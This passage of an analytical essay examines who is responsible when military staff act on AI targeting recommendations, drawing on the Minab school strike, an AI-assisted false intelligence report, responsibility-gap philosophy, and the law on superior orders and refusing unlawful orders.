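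An official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that a strike had hit the school site. But President Trump at first blamed Iran. In May, Centcom's commander told a congressional committee that the attack "correlated" with a US strike, and in June Trump said that "nobody did that on purpose". In July, members of Congress demanded the findings of the Pentagon's probe (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*).

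In October, Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that Hegseth's advisers had told staff not to expect publication before the elections of 3 November. By early December there was still no sign of a public version. Until one appears, the claims about overreliance on Maven depend on unnamed officials describing a document that outsiders can't read. Those officials may also have reasons to prefer blaming software, since that is easier on colleagues than blaming the people who cut the staff or approved the list.

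A useful public version would include the file the commander saw, the dates of its images, and a record of who opened it and for how long. It would also show what Maven displayed about the site and whether anyone asked for vetting. Readers could then tell whether the commander ignored a visible warning or never received one.

### A false report about a Chinese ship

At Minab, the software seems to have passed on an old human error. In another case from the same war, AI was involved in producing a false intelligence report, sources told CNN (Lillis and Cohen, 2026, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*). The report, which circulated across the US military in the spring of 2026, stated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme, and the military started making plans in response.

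A mistake like this is harder to catch than a wrong label on a building. Anyone with a recent satellite picture could have seen the playground in Minab, but a picture of a ship doesn't show what is in its hold. The reader of a written report has to trust its writer or check the sources. Fluent prose doesn't help much in judging whether a report is true, because a language model can write an invented claim as smoothly as a true one.

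Alarming reports also deserve more suspicion than the tool's average accuracy suggests. As with Patriot's missile warnings in 2003, most alarms can be false when real threats are rare, even if the tool seldom errs. Busy officers make the problem worse if they pass on the frightening reports fastest.

Starting to plan may have been reasonable. If the report had been true, waiting could have let the cargo reach its destination, and staff can easily cancel a plan. An order to act against a Chinese ship would have been far harder to reverse and could have led to a confrontation with China. A sensible headquarters might therefore begin planning on weak evidence while someone checks the source, provided no one may act until the check is finished.

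Whether this was deference depends on what people did with the claim before they sent it on. An analyst who copied it from an AI summary without opening the underlying documents would have deferred to the machine. The officers who read the finished report may have had no idea that AI was involved, in which case they were trusting a colleague, as the air-warfare officer on Vincennes did. The error may also have come from the data, if the AI accurately summarised a false document. Command policy matters in each of these cases, because a headquarters can require analysts to mark AI-written passages and attach the original source.

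How the error was found also matters. A rule requiring a second source to confirm any such claim would probably catch the next error too. But if someone just happened to ask where the claim came from, the same headquarters could miss the next one on a busier day.

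## Who is responsible when a recommendation is followed

The dispute over Minab mixes up four questions: who caused the deaths, who is morally to blame, who committed a crime, and which state is responsible. A person can cause a death without being to blame for it, or be to blame without having committed a crime. Suppose that in the farm case the gathering was a wake, the bomb killed nine mourners, and everyone who handled the nomination honestly believed the farm was a command post.

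| | Analyst | Commander | Pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helped cause the deaths | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Morally to blame | Partly, for leaving the intercept record closed | Partly, if he knew how little his staff checked | No |
| Guilty of a war crime | Almost certainly not | Probably not | Almost certainly not |

The mourners would have lived if any one of the analyst, the commander, the pilot or whoever set up the software had refused, so causation does little to settle who is to blame. Blame depends on what each person could have known and done. The analyst could have opened the intercept record, though she had sixty entries to review and did not choose that workload. The commander saw three officers who seemed to agree, but he had some control over how much time they had. The pilot had neither the evidence nor any say in how the staff worked.

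The state whose forces carried out the strike answers for all three. Under the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, a party to a conflict is responsible for everything members of its armed forces do, so victims need not show which officer was at fault, but they must still show that the attack broke a rule. A genuine accident may not break any rule, but the unopened record suggests that the staff skipped a feasible check.

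Responsibility is harder to assign in coalitions. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional forum, describes a commander with 90 seconds to act on a recommendation from an ally's AI model, which he did not build and cannot fully audit. He is bound by Australian law even if the model reflects the ally's standards, and Australia is responsible for the strike. The ally might share responsibility if it knowingly helped with an unlawful attack, but its knowledge is difficult to prove if it trusted its own model.

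### The responsibility gap

In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) starts from the idea that people are responsible only for what they knew about and could control. An operating manual describes how a machine will behave, so an operator who follows it accepts responsibility for the results. If the machine behaves differently, the manufacturer is responsible. But neither can fully predict a machine that keeps learning in use. Matthias imagines a lift that learns a building's traffic patterns and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour. A responsibility gap is a harm for which it would be unfair to hold anyone responsible, because nobody foresaw or controlled the machine's part in it.

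Adding a human supervisor may not help. As Matthias points out, people can't supervise a machine that has more information than they do or works too fast for them.

In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) applies a similar argument to war. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have surrendered, and considers who could be held responsible.

- The programmers could not, if they had warned the buyers of the risk. They also can't control what a learning system later decides, just as parents can't answer for children who have left home.
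- The commanding officer seems a better candidate. An officer who fires long-range artillery accepts that some shells may land off target, and is responsible when they do. Sparrow accepts this comparison for weapons that merely go astray. But if a weapon really chooses its own targets, he thinks it becomes unfair to blame the officer for its choices.
- The machine could not answer for it either, because punishment requires something that can suffer.

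Sparrow concludes that using autonomous weapons would be wrong, because a just war requires that someone can fairly be held responsible for the killing. He accepts that human approval avoids the problem for a while. But he thinks a version of it returns when a fighter pilot relies on AI to label aircraft as friend or foe, because someone must still be responsible for the label.

The farm case has no gap of this kind. Everyone in targeting knows intelligence goes out of date, and the analyst could have found the age of the radio fix in a few clicks. There would be a gap if the software had learned a false pattern that careful testing had missed and every source the analyst could open had supported the label.

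Such cases also occur without AI, since a good forgery can mislead a careful staff. In the Lieber Institute's *Responsible AI Symposium*, the law professor Chris Jenks notes that the law already accepts that sometimes nobody is criminally liable for an unforeseeable human error, and asks why AI should be different. Sparrow accepts accidents as exceptions, but considers a means of war unacceptable if typically nobody can be held responsible for the deaths it causes. The disagreement therefore depends partly on how common unforeseeable errors are. Once a force has discovered an error, it can foresee others of the same kind, though retraining the software may introduce new kinds.

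Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues report in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?* that some writers worry soldiers will take less care if they can blame a machine. Their own experiment with labelled battlefield scenes did not really test this, because participants who ignored the labels had no reason to blame them.

### Blaming the decision to use the system

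Critics of the responsibility gap argument focus on the decision to use the software, which comes before the strike. Wood (2024) argues that in almost all cases, identifiable people are responsible for deploying a system and for the consequences. Schulzke replies to Sparrow in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility* that the military chain of command determines who is responsible.

Filler argues in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* that any accountability gap results from an institution's deliberate or negligent choice. He says officers should not use a system in settings where they can't reliably understand how it will behave. He compares them to a ship's captain who is asleep when her crew causes a collision. The navy still holds her responsible because it was her job to build a crew that could sail safely without her.

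Suppose a commander adopts a system knowing that 2% of its target identifications are wrong, and approves 100 strikes based on them. He should expect about two to hit the wrong target, even though he can't tell which. Whether he deserves blame depends on the alternatives. If his analysts would have made five such mistakes without the system, adopting it was probably right. Filler argues that refusing a tool that would spare civilians can also be a moral failure. But if the commander uses the system in towns at night, where he knows it is wrong 30% of the time, he can't excuse the deaths by saying that each recommendation looked convincing.

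This reply works well against a commander who chose the system and knew its limits, but less well against one who was given software that a ministry bought and a contractor updated last month. In that case the ministry may deserve most of the blame, but it is furthest from the strike, and its officials may never have heard of the farm.

### The moral crumple zone

An organisation may blame someone who had little control. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, studied accidents involving automated systems and their media coverage. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator takes the blame, which protects the technological system (EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers). Her examples include the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the safety driver in an Uber car (blog post, *Moral crumple zones*).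 Slate's *Why do blame humans when automation fails?* (2016) adds that US regulations make airline pilots legally responsible for the aircraft even while software is flying it.

The gap argument concerns whether blaming someone would be fair, while Elish describes what organisations do, so both can be right about the same accident. In the farm case, the pilot is nearest to the explosion, but the analyst worked most closely with the software, and her selection is the first documented human approval. An inquiry could easily attribute the deaths to her failure to check. That would be partly true, since she could have opened the record, but it would leave out whoever gave her sixty entries to review.

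The earlier air-defence cases only partly fit this pattern. US Central Command found no negligence by the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado, and the Secretary of Defense had the censure of the air-warfare officer on Vincennes withdrawn. Armed forces may protect their operators as well as their equipment, in which case nobody takes the blame.

### Advice that its users can't explain

In *AlphaGo’s Move 37 and Its Implications for AI‑Supported Military Decision‑Making*, the Oxford philosopher Thomas Simpson argues that AI will move responsibility away from commanders even when they make the final decision. He begins with a 2016 game of Go in which the program AlphaGo played a move that, by its own estimate, a human would have chosen one time in 10,000. Experts watching thought the move was a mistake, but it helped AlphaGo win.

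Military software might give similar advice, such as sending a tank where an army would normally send infantry. The commander can't judge the plan by the usual principles, because the plan breaks them. She knows only how reliable the system is in general, which the people who tested and approved it were responsible for establishing. Simpson concludes that if she uses the system as instructed, responsibility for the result rests mainly with those who authorise and regulate it. He extends this to ordinary-looking recommendations, and adds that she would lose credit for victories as well as blame for failures.

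Simpson distinguishes being responsible from being blameworthy. Some person or institution is always responsible for using the system, but a death may still be nobody's fault if the expected benefits justified the risk. For autonomous weapons, he also requires that the weapons expose civilians to less risk than fighting without the weapons would, and to as little as technology allows.

Simpson objects to keeping a person in the process merely to carry the liability. In his example, an operator must hold down a button while a defence system engages 1,000 incoming targets in five seconds. She formally approves every shot but has no time to judge any of them, and he calls putting her in that position exploitative.

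His argument is strongest for complicated plans that can be judged only by their outcome. It is weaker for target nominations, because someone may be able to check whether a radio is still at a farm. Testing is also easier in Go. A later version of AlphaGo played itself 4.9 million times, and each game had a clear winner, whereas a headquarters may never learn who was at the farm.

Filler holds commanders to a stricter standard. He considers trusting an algorithm without questioning it ethically no different from ordering fire on an unverified report. But questioning helps only if it can produce new information. A commander who could ask how old the radio fix is, but doesn't, is at fault in a way that Simpson's button operator is not.

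Filler also argues that logs can make accountability clearer by recording what information people had and which options they rejected. At the farm, a log could show that the analyst never opened the intercept record and that the commander's slide didn't give the record's age. An inquiry would still have to judge whether anyone acted wrongly. A log that starts when the analyst opens the file would make her look more responsible than she was, because it would leave out the decisions about staffing and tempo. A fair log would include those decisions and who made them.

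### War crimes and honest mistakes

Under the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC), a conviction generally requires both intent and knowledge, not just moral blame. *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes* (Scharf and Bazzy, 2026) explains that a person has knowledge under the statute if they are aware of the relevant facts, or realise that a result will follow if events take their normal course. The people who attacked the farm intended to destroy a command post and did not know that they were attacking mourners.

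They made a mistake of fact, meaning they were wrong about the situation rather than the law. Scharf and Bazzy suggest that liability may depend on whether relying on the faulty AI was reasonable, given its known limitations. Article 32 of the Rome Statute is more favourable to the accused because it excludes responsibility if the mistake negates the mental element of the crime, which an honest but careless belief can do. The analyst would therefore have a defence to a charge of intentionally attacking civilians, even if a competent colleague would have opened the record.

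Reasonableness still matters as evidence, because a court may doubt that anyone really held an absurd belief. A commander who had been told that people were holding a wake at the farm could not rely on the software's 87 per cent figure. Reasonableness also matters for offences based on carelessness, which some national laws include.

Recklessness lies between knowledge and carelessness, and means being aware of a serious risk and unjustifiably going ahead. Whether it is enough for a war crime depends on the court and the offence. In the 2003 Galić case, judges at the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that recklessness could be enough for the crime of attacking civilians. In the 2009 Bemba case, ICC judges held that the statute's general rule on intent and knowledge does not cover merely accepting a foreseen risk. The UN mission's finding of recklessness at Minab would therefore help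 a prosecutor more in some courts than in others.

Scharf and Bazzy acknowledge that recklessness is usually not enough to convict someone of an international crime, but argue that the ICC's 2014 conviction of Germain Katanga supports a more flexible approach. Katanga, a Congolese militia leader, had helped supply weapons for an attack on the village of Bogoro. The court convicted him as an accessory because he knowingly contributed to a group that was committing crimes. By analogy, Scharf and Bazzy would treat the AI as a "digital co-perpetrator" and hold people liable as accessories if they knowingly use it in ways that make unlawful attacks more likely. The analogy is weak in the farm case because everyone involved meant to hit a lawful target, while the group Katanga helped meant to commit crimes.

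Proving who knew what is a further problem. Woodcock and Dorsey (2026), in *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law*, write that relying on data known to be outdated, as at Minab, is arguably reckless disregard for civilians rather than a genuine accident. They cite a former Defense Intelligence Agency analyst who said in a documentary that target records went years without review, although the rules required revalidation every three to five years. The analyst said managers knew this and accepted it.

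If true, this is strong evidence against the institution, but a criminal court tries individuals. At Minab, an analyst had noticed years earlier that the site had changed, and a commander later approved the attack. Perhaps nobody knew both that the record was wrong and that a strike was coming. A court can't combine what two people knew to convict one of them. The state's responsibility can be clear even when no individual is guilty, because it doesn't depend on one person having known both facts.

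Woodcock and Dorsey warn that fast targeting with AI could change what counts as a reasonable mistake. If every headquarters starts approving targets in 90 seconds, a commander who does the same will look normal. Courts could avoid this by asking whether the target required a decision that fast.

### Command responsibility when the subordinate is software

Command responsibility makes a commander liable for subordinates' crimes that he knew or should have known about and failed to prevent or punish. Scharf and Bazzy describe it as resting on the commander's duties to train subordinates, to intervene before they break the law, and to discipline them afterwards. Because "should have known" is a lower bar than intent, the doctrine is attractive when nobody meant to kill civilians.

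Jenks imagines a case in which a human pilot and an AI aircraft each mistake a school for a command post. Their commander learns of both errors but sends them out again, and they keep attacking the wrong buildings. Jenks thinks the commander could be criminally liable because the harm is foreseeable by then. He argues that nobody would be liable for the AI's first error if it was not reasonably foreseeable.

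Command responsibility fits software poorly because it makes a commander liable for another person's crime, and software, having no intent, commits no crime. Human analysts who make honest mistakes usually commit no war crime either, so a commander who failed to supervise them would not normally be liable under the doctrine. In the farm case, the commander approved the strike himself, so a court would first ask what he knew and intended, not whether he had failed to control somebody else.

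Scharf and Bazzy propose that courts treat AI systems as "digital subordinates". Commanders would have to make sure that developers had designed and tested the software to comply with the law. They would also have to monitor its use and intervene when it went wrong. Any discipline would apply to people, because software can't be punished in any useful sense. The proposal also treats developers, procurement officers and operators as commanders of a sort, since each controls part of what the system does. Scharf and Bazzy say this would need no new treaty, and they prefer it to strict liability, which would punish people without proof of fault.

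A clear advantage of the proposal is that a commander could no longer avoid blame by never asking how often the system was wrong. Commanders already have a duty to seek out reasonably available information, and the proposal would apply that duty to software.

Applying command responsibility to software would require a court to decide what counts as a crime by something that can't intend anything. If any wrongful death were enough, a commander's liability could depend on whether a person or software made the error. Suppose an analyst carelessly labels a farm a command post, and the commander has failed to notice her poor record. He has no command responsibility, because she committed no crime. If software with the same record produced the same label, he could be guilty of a war crime.

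The doctrine is also hard to apply to developers, because it normally requires effective control over subordinates, and a programmer who wrote part of the software two years before a strike can't stop it. The Rome Statute also requires judges to interpret crimes strictly and resolve ambiguity in favour of the accused, so the ICC may have less room to adapt the doctrine than Scharf and Bazzy suggest. They acknowledge that "should have known" is hard to apply to an opaque system.

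A separate offence of negligently approving or supervising a military AI system would avoid the fiction that software is a subordinate. Jenks mentions a related idea from the law professor Geoff Corn, which would make testers and buyers liable for dangerous errors they should have foreseen and could have prevented. Legislators would have to create such an offence, but it would describe more accurately what the accused did wrong. Armed forces can already use ordinary discipline for less serious failures.

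### What the executor did not know

No force could operate if every pilot reinvestigated every target. The pilot over the farm is excused because he had reason to trust the people who checked the target, saw nothing that contradicted them, and could not have learned more in the time he had. The same is true of a Tomahawk crew that receives only coordinates. The pilot and the crew may still feel terrible afterwards, but that is not evidence that they are guilty.

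Small changes to the facts can remove the excuse. Suppose the pilot sees children running between the parked vehicles, a radio call would take twenty seconds, and the people at the farm are not about to attack anyone. He would then be at fault himself for not calling, even if the controller would have wrongly reassured him. Because he can't take back the bomb, he needs far less evidence to justify a question than to prove that the target is wrong.

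The pilot may also have reason, long before he reaches the target, to ask how the staff identified it. If friends on the staff have told him that analysts approve names after checking only that the person is a man, he can no longer assume that someone has examined the evidence. He had hours before take-off to ask. He would be more at fault if he had told the briefing officer to leave out the sources so that he wouldn't have to think about them.

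Time pressure can excuse someone for not questioning a recommendation, but only if time was short. The Patriot crew had about a minute, believed a missile was coming at them, and used some of that minute to send an identification query. A pilot who could circle for ten minutes does not have that excuse, even if headquarters wants the strike finished quickly. If his commanders punish people who ask questions, they share the blame for his silence.

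A subordinate who carries out an order without asking about the AI recommendation behind it will rarely be guilty of a war crime, because suspecting a mistake is not the same as knowing about it. Some national courts, however, treat deliberately avoiding the truth as knowledge. If the subordinate does ask and the answer is inadequate, whether they must refuse the order also depends on the law of superior orders and the duty to verify targets.

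The staff also have a duty to tell the executor when software nominated the target. If they leave this out of his briefing, he won't know to ask how the software performs at night or whether anyone checked its sources, and they are responsible for those questions going unasked.

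## When a recommendation or an order must be refused

Nobody has a legal duty to obey software. The analyst could have left the farm off her list, and the commander could have rejected the nomination, without disobeying anyone. Once the commander approved the strike, though, the pilot had an order and could have faced a court-martial for refusing it. The fact that software proposed the target makes no legal difference, because the order came from the commander.

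A commander can also make recommendations binding by ordering staff to accept them. Intelligence officers told +972 Magazine that the Israeli army gave such an order for Lavender's selections, which the army denies. An analyst given such an order can ask whether it is lawful even if she knows nothing about the person selected.

### Following orders as a defence

Lassa Oppenheim, who wrote a standard textbook on international law, held in 1906 that soldiers who broke the laws of war under orders should not be punished, because only their commanders were responsible. Charles Garraway, a former British military lawyer, traces in Articles of War's *In Honor of Yoram Dinstein* (2024) how courts abandoned that view. In 1921, a German court convicted two submarine officers over the killing of survivors in lifeboats from the hospital ship Llandovery Castle. The judges accepted that subordinates can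 normally assume an order is lawful, but not when everyone, including the accused, knows it is illegal.

The Allies ruled out the defence of superior orders altogether for the Nuremberg trials. They had Nazi leaders in mind, who could hardly claim to be carrying out someone else's plans. Judges in later trials were less strict. In the Hostage Case, the American tribunal protected subordinates who did not know an order was illegal and "could not reasonably have been expected to know" (quoted in Garraway, 1999, *Superior orders and the International Criminal Court*).

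National courts then had to decide how obvious the illegality must be. In October 1956, Israeli border police shot dead nearly fifty Arab villagers returning to Kafr Qasim from work, unaware that a curfew had begun. The police commander had ordered his men to shoot anyone outside. A military court convicted eight men in 1958, writing that a warning should fly like a black flag over such an order. The Jerusalem court that tried Adolf Eichmann used the same image, according to Articles of War's *Al Hassan Symposium*.

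Lieutenant William Calley, convicted of murdering at least 22 unarmed villagers at My Lai in Vietnam, said his captain had ordered the killings. His lawyers wanted the court to judge him by what a soldier "of the commonest understanding" would have realised, a lower standard that would have excused more people. In 1973, the US Court of Military Appeals kept the standard of ordinary understanding. In Canada, a jury acquitted Imre Finta, a former Hungarian police captain accused of helping to deport more than 8,000 Jews, and the Supreme Court upheld the acquittal in 1994.

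| Rule | When someone who obeyed is still responsible |
|---|---|
| Nuremberg Charter, Article 8 (1945) | Always, though the court may reduce the punishment |
| Kafr Qasim judgment (1958) | The order is unlawful on its face, so flagrantly that it "pierces the eye and revolts the heart" |
| Calley (1973) and the current US Rule for Courts-Martial 916(d) | He knew the order was unlawful, or a person of ordinary sense and understanding would have known |
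| Finta (1994) | The order offends the conscience of every reasonable, right-thinking person and is obviously and flagrantly wrong, unless he had no moral choice but to obey |
| Rome Statute, Article 33 (1998) | He had no legal duty to obey, or he knew the order was unlawful, or it was manifestly unlawful |

Under Article 33, orders to commit genocide or crimes against humanity always count as manifestly unlawful, so the defence is available only for war crimes.

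The ICC first discussed the article in its judgment against Al Hassan, who had served the armed group that ruled Timbuktu. The judges held that the defence covers people who commit a crime themselves but not those who assist. Fin-Jasper Langmack, a German foreign ministry lawyer, objects in the Al Hassan symposium that someone organising supplies from a distant command centre may find it even harder to judge an order than the person at the scene. An analyst who prepares a target file may have the same difficulty. She would be guilty of assisting only if she knew enough about the crime, so the ruling would matter mainly if she knew the facts but believed the order was lawful.

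All these rules concern punishment after the event. *The Defence of Superior Orders in the Modern Law of Armed Conflict* (Green, 1993) also describes a duty under customary law to disobey orders so manifestly illegal that a subordinate knows or ought to know it.

### Obeying and refusing under US military law

Under the US *Manual for Courts-Martial* (2019), a court may infer that an order to perform a military duty is lawful, and a subordinate disobeys it at their own peril. The inference does not apply to a "patently illegal order", such as one to commit a crime. The Navy-Marine Corps Court of Criminal Appeals repeated this rule in *United States v. Hayes* (2025).

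A military judge decides afterwards whether the order was lawful. If it was, the subordinate's honest belief that it wasn't is no defence. Wilfully disobeying a superior officer is punishable by up to five years' confinement or, in time of war, by death.

Suppose a pilot thinks there is a 30% chance that an order is unlawful, but its illegality would not be plain to an ordinary person. He has a defence if he obeys and the order was unlawful, but he has committed a crime if he refuses and it was lawful. A pilot who thinks only of his own legal safety will therefore obey any order that is not plainly unlawful, however likely he thinks it is to be unlawful.

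Maurer (2026), in *Congress Must Define ‘Unlawful Order’ Under Military Law*, points out that obeying an unlawful order is not in itself an offence under US military law. A soldier who obeys one risks prosecution only if the act itself was a crime. Army doctrine nevertheless says that soldiers must disobey unlawful orders, and officers, unlike enlisted troops, do not swear to obey the president.

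### When the defect is in the data

The officers who attacked the lifeboats had questioned the survivors and knew who they were. Calley could see that the villagers were unarmed. The Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* gives an order to fire on the shipwrecked as an example of a clearly illegal order. A sailor can recognise the crime from the order and the scene in front of him, without an intelligence file.

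The pilot's order to bomb the farm, by contrast, looks lawful, because it gives him coordinates and describes the target as a "command post". The order is flawed because it relies on an old radio intercept that he has never seen. The Kafr Qasim judges deliberately excluded cases like this, writing that "hidden or half-hidden" unlawfulness did not oblige a soldier to disobey. Even under the strict Nuremberg rule, the pilot would not be convicted, because he made an honest mistake about the facts and so committed no crime for the order to excuse.

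Garraway gives an older example of a hidden defect. The Rome Statute bans certain bullets that expand in the body, but few private soldiers could identify one. If an army issues them, Garraway thinks the main wrong is issuing them, not firing them in good faith. In such cases, Italian law holds the person who carries out a criminal order liable unless a mistake of fact led them to think it was lawful (Sergio, 2026, *Fulfilment of duty and unlawful orders*).

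Orders based on AI recommendations may also be unusually easy to accept. According to Maurer, nobody has studied how service members who are not lawyers judge whether an order is lawful. From experience as a soldier and military lawyer, Maurer suspects that they question an order less when the person giving it far outranks them, the task is routine, and they trust that person to have taken legal advice. The farm order met all three conditions, since it came from a senior commander, in the usual format, after a lawyer had reviewed it.

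Maurer also cites a survey of more than 700 paratroopers from the late 1970s. Those most committed to the military were the most likely to favour obeying legal orders, even immoral ones, but not clearly illegal ones such as orders to take part in war crimes. This is some reassurance about the lifeboats, but not about the farm, where a conscientious paratrooper would have considered the order legal. People may also act differently from how they answer a survey.

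### Verify, presume, cancel

Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty, makes a state responsible for the acts of its armed forces. It also contains duties that apply when an order looks lawful. The United States signed the treaty but never ratified it, so its rules bind the country only where they are also customary law.

**Verifying the target.** Under Article 57, those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. "Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances at the time. It was feasible for the analyst to open the intercept record and for the commander to ask how old it was. The United States accepts a duty to take feasible precautions and judges commanders on the information available to them at the time. That standard rightly protects a commander whose staff gave him a convincing forgery, but it should not protect one whose staff left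 an available record unopened because he had told them not to bother.

Under Article 52, if there is doubt whether a home, a school or a place of worship is in military use, an attacker must presume that it is not. The treaty sets no numerical threshold for doubt. Britain has said that it applies the presumption only where substantial doubt remains after an assessment. The Pentagon originally denied in its manual that customary law contained such a presumption. Since July 2023, the manual has required commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives.

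The American wording may make it easier to rely on software. Suppose the software labels the farmhouse "probable command post, 87 per cent". An officer applying the treaty should ask whether doubt remains, and an eleven-hour-old radio fix is a good reason for doubt. An officer applying the US wording might reply that the label is information indicating a military objective, but the label only summarises other evidence. If the label could rebut the presumption without anyone checking that evidence, the presumption would not protect people the software had misidentified.

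**Calling off the attack.** Article 57 also requires forces to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. This part of the article does not mention planners or commanders, and the ICRC's commentary on the treaty applies it above all to the people carrying out the attack. The Pentagon's manual also lists cancelling or suspending an attack in response to new information as a precaution to consider. A pilot who sees that the target is civilian and therefore doesn't drop his bomb is doing what the law requires, even if nobody has withdrawn the order.

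States connect these duties to refusal in different ways. Grimal and Pollard write in *The Duty to Take Precautions in Hostilities, and the Disobeying of Orders* that US soldiers may disobey only clearly unlawful orders, while German practice requires orders to respect human dignity and serve a military purpose. In 2003, the German major Florian Pfaff refused to keep working on a military software project because he feared it would support the war in Iraq. The Federal Administrative Court ruled in 2005 that his freedom of conscience protected him, but an American officer who refused on the same grounds would probably have lost the case.

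An analyst may face an order that breaks the duty to verify, such as one to approve men after checking only their sex, although she has time to read the files. She can see what is wrong with the order, but it may not be manifestly unlawful if her superiors say that lawyers have approved the procedure. She should object and ask for the instruction in writing. If they also tell her to record the files as verified, she must refuse that part whatever the truth about the men, because knowingly making a false official statement to deceive someone is a crime under US military law.

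### Raz on authority and clear mistakes

The law determines when a court will excuse obedience, but a person may also want to know when it is right to follow an order without reconsidering the reasons for it. Joseph Raz, a legal philosopher, gave an influential answer in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). He argued that an authority is normally justified if people act better on the reasons they already have by following its directives than by deciding for themselves. The pilot, for example, has reasons to spare mourners and to stop an enemy headquarters before any order reaches him.

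Like the officer who overruled her ship's more accurate warning system, a pilot who second-guesses a staff more accurate than he is can add more errors than he corrects. He benefits from their accuracy only if he lets the order settle the matter, rather than weighing it with other considerations and deciding for himself each time.

Raz allowed that authority could be justified on some subjects and not on others. A headquarters may deserve deference on vehicles in open desert but not on houses in a town at night, where its software is wrong 30% of the time and nobody checks the results. A pilot who knows this has reason to question an order about such a house before he sees anything odd about it. He may be an even worse judge of the house than the software, but he can ask someone to look again instead of relying on either judgment.

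Raz left open whether a directive is still binding when it contains a clear mistake. He argued that an exception for clear mistakes would at least be workable, because people can notice them without repeating the whole judgment. In his example, someone adds up some thirty numbers, exactly one of which has a decimal fraction. If the total is a whole number, anyone can see that it is wrong without redoing the sum.

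The same example raises a serious objection to an exception for clear mistakes. The missing fraction is a tiny error, while a total that is wrong by thousands may look normal. Grave targeting errors can be just as hard to see. At Minab, the record of a naval facility was terribly wrong, but a Tomahawk crew with only coordinates could not have noticed the error, so the exception would not have helped them.

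Widening the exception to cover all grave mistakes would not work either. The crew would have to examine the evidence for every target to find out whether an order contained one, and then they would no longer be deferring. But people can often tell how bad a mistake would be without knowing whether anyone has made one. A pilot knows that a house in a town at night probably has people asleep in it. That is a reason to ask a question before releasing a bomb, but not enough to show that the order is wrong.

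A mistake the crew cannot see may also be clear to someone else in the chain, and more people could notice it if staff passed the date of the newest evidence down with the order.

### Two minutes before release

*Defending the Indefensible*, an article from the Australian Army, argues that soldiers in danger may be incapable of judging whether an order is legal and will obey instinctively, as they were trained to do. Vallini (2026), in *Guidance orders coercive orders*, treats this instinctive obedience as the basis of the defence in Article 33. An executor therefore needs to have settled most of the question of legality beforehand.

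Suppose a pilot is two minutes from releasing a bomb. He has a working camera, and a radio call takes twenty seconds.

In the first case, the order is plainly criminal. An earlier bomb has destroyed a truck, and two wounded, unarmed men are crawling away from it. The controller tells the pilot to kill them. He must refuse, and he needs only a few seconds to do so. His duty would be the same if software had marked the men as active threats, because he can see that they are helpless. He should say that he will not attack and why, then report the order when he lands.

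In the second case, the pilot sees something that contradicts the order. His briefing describes a command post, but the camera shows people carrying a coffin out of the farmhouse with a crowd behind it. The order was not criminal when he received it, and it may still be lawful, since an enemy commander could be attending the funeral. But he now has a specific reason to think the identification is wrong. He should hold the bomb and call the controller. If the controller tells him what the staff know about the crowd, he can reconsider. If the controller only repeats the order, the pilot should not release the bomb.

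Advice written for less urgent orders could mislead a pilot ordered to drop a bomb. The Orders Project's *Responding to Potentially Unlawful Orders* tells US service members to get a clear order, preferably in writing, but not to delay compliance while seeking clarification. It says they should refuse if they know the order breaks the law or if it requires a clearly criminal act. This is sensible for an order to move to another base, which a commander can reverse next week, but if a pilot drops a bomb while waiting for clarification, the answer will come too late to stop the strike.

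In the third case, the pilot is only vaguely uneasy. The briefing felt rushed and the farm looks quiet, but nothing contradicts the description. Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 such orders are wrong, and that pilots feel uneasy about 40% of the wrong orders and 10% of the sound ones. Refusing whenever they feel uneasy would stop 8 wrong strikes and 98 sound ones. If a contradiction as striking as the coffin appears in half of the wrong strikes and 1% of the sound ones, about half of the orders it casts doubt on are wrong. These rates are invented, but they show why vague unease and a striking contradiction call for different responses.

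The uneasy pilot should spend his twenty seconds on a question with a short answer, such as how old the latest evidence is. If drone footage from ten minutes ago shows staff officers and radio masts, he can go ahead. If the evidence is eleven hours old, he has a specific doubt about a house and should ask the commander to suspend the strike. If nobody knows, he should ask for a delay, because the farm poses no immediate threat. A commander who considers the doubt and confirms the order takes on most of the responsibility for it. The pilot may then obey without much fear of punishment, but if he still has good reason to think that families are inside, he must decide for himself whether obeying is morally right.

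In the fourth case, there is no sign of error, so the pilot should carry out the order. He may still kill the wrong people. At the same invented rates, 12 of the 894 orders that cause no unease are wrong. *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) describes a real mistake of this kind. In August 2009, Ramos led a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan that had been fighting for twenty hours. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in, snipers reported movement, and a machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised the team to fire, but it fired on the wrong location and wounded two Rangers. Ramos immediately told the commander that the decision and the responsibility were his own.

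Ramos believes that software that flagged contradictions between the sensor feeds might have changed the outcome. Garraway defends Article 33 as fair to soldiers who get no such warning and obey in good faith, while others have the information that makes the order illegal.

### The cost of a wrong refusal

A pilot who wrongly refuses to bomb a real command post may leave its staff free to direct artillery at a town that night. How much harm the refusal does depends largely on whether someone else can act later. If the post will still be there in the morning, the refusal may do little more than require a second flight, but if the target is a launcher about to fire, there may be no time for anyone else to strike it.

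Air defence leaves the least room for refusal. An operator with two minutes to stop an incoming missile may get everyone at the base killed by waiting, so justifying a refusal usually takes a specific contradiction, such as a friendly aircraft calling on the radio from the same position, rather than vague unease. Petrov had reasons of this kind, but the officers on Vincennes never looked for any.

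Frequent refusals also weaken the trust a chain of command depends on. Other units may advance because they expect a strike that is then refused. Shulkitas (2026) warns in *The Discipline of Refusal* that a force that carries out any order is a disaster once it receives a bad one, but that a force quick to refuse is also dangerous.

### The American dispute since November 2025

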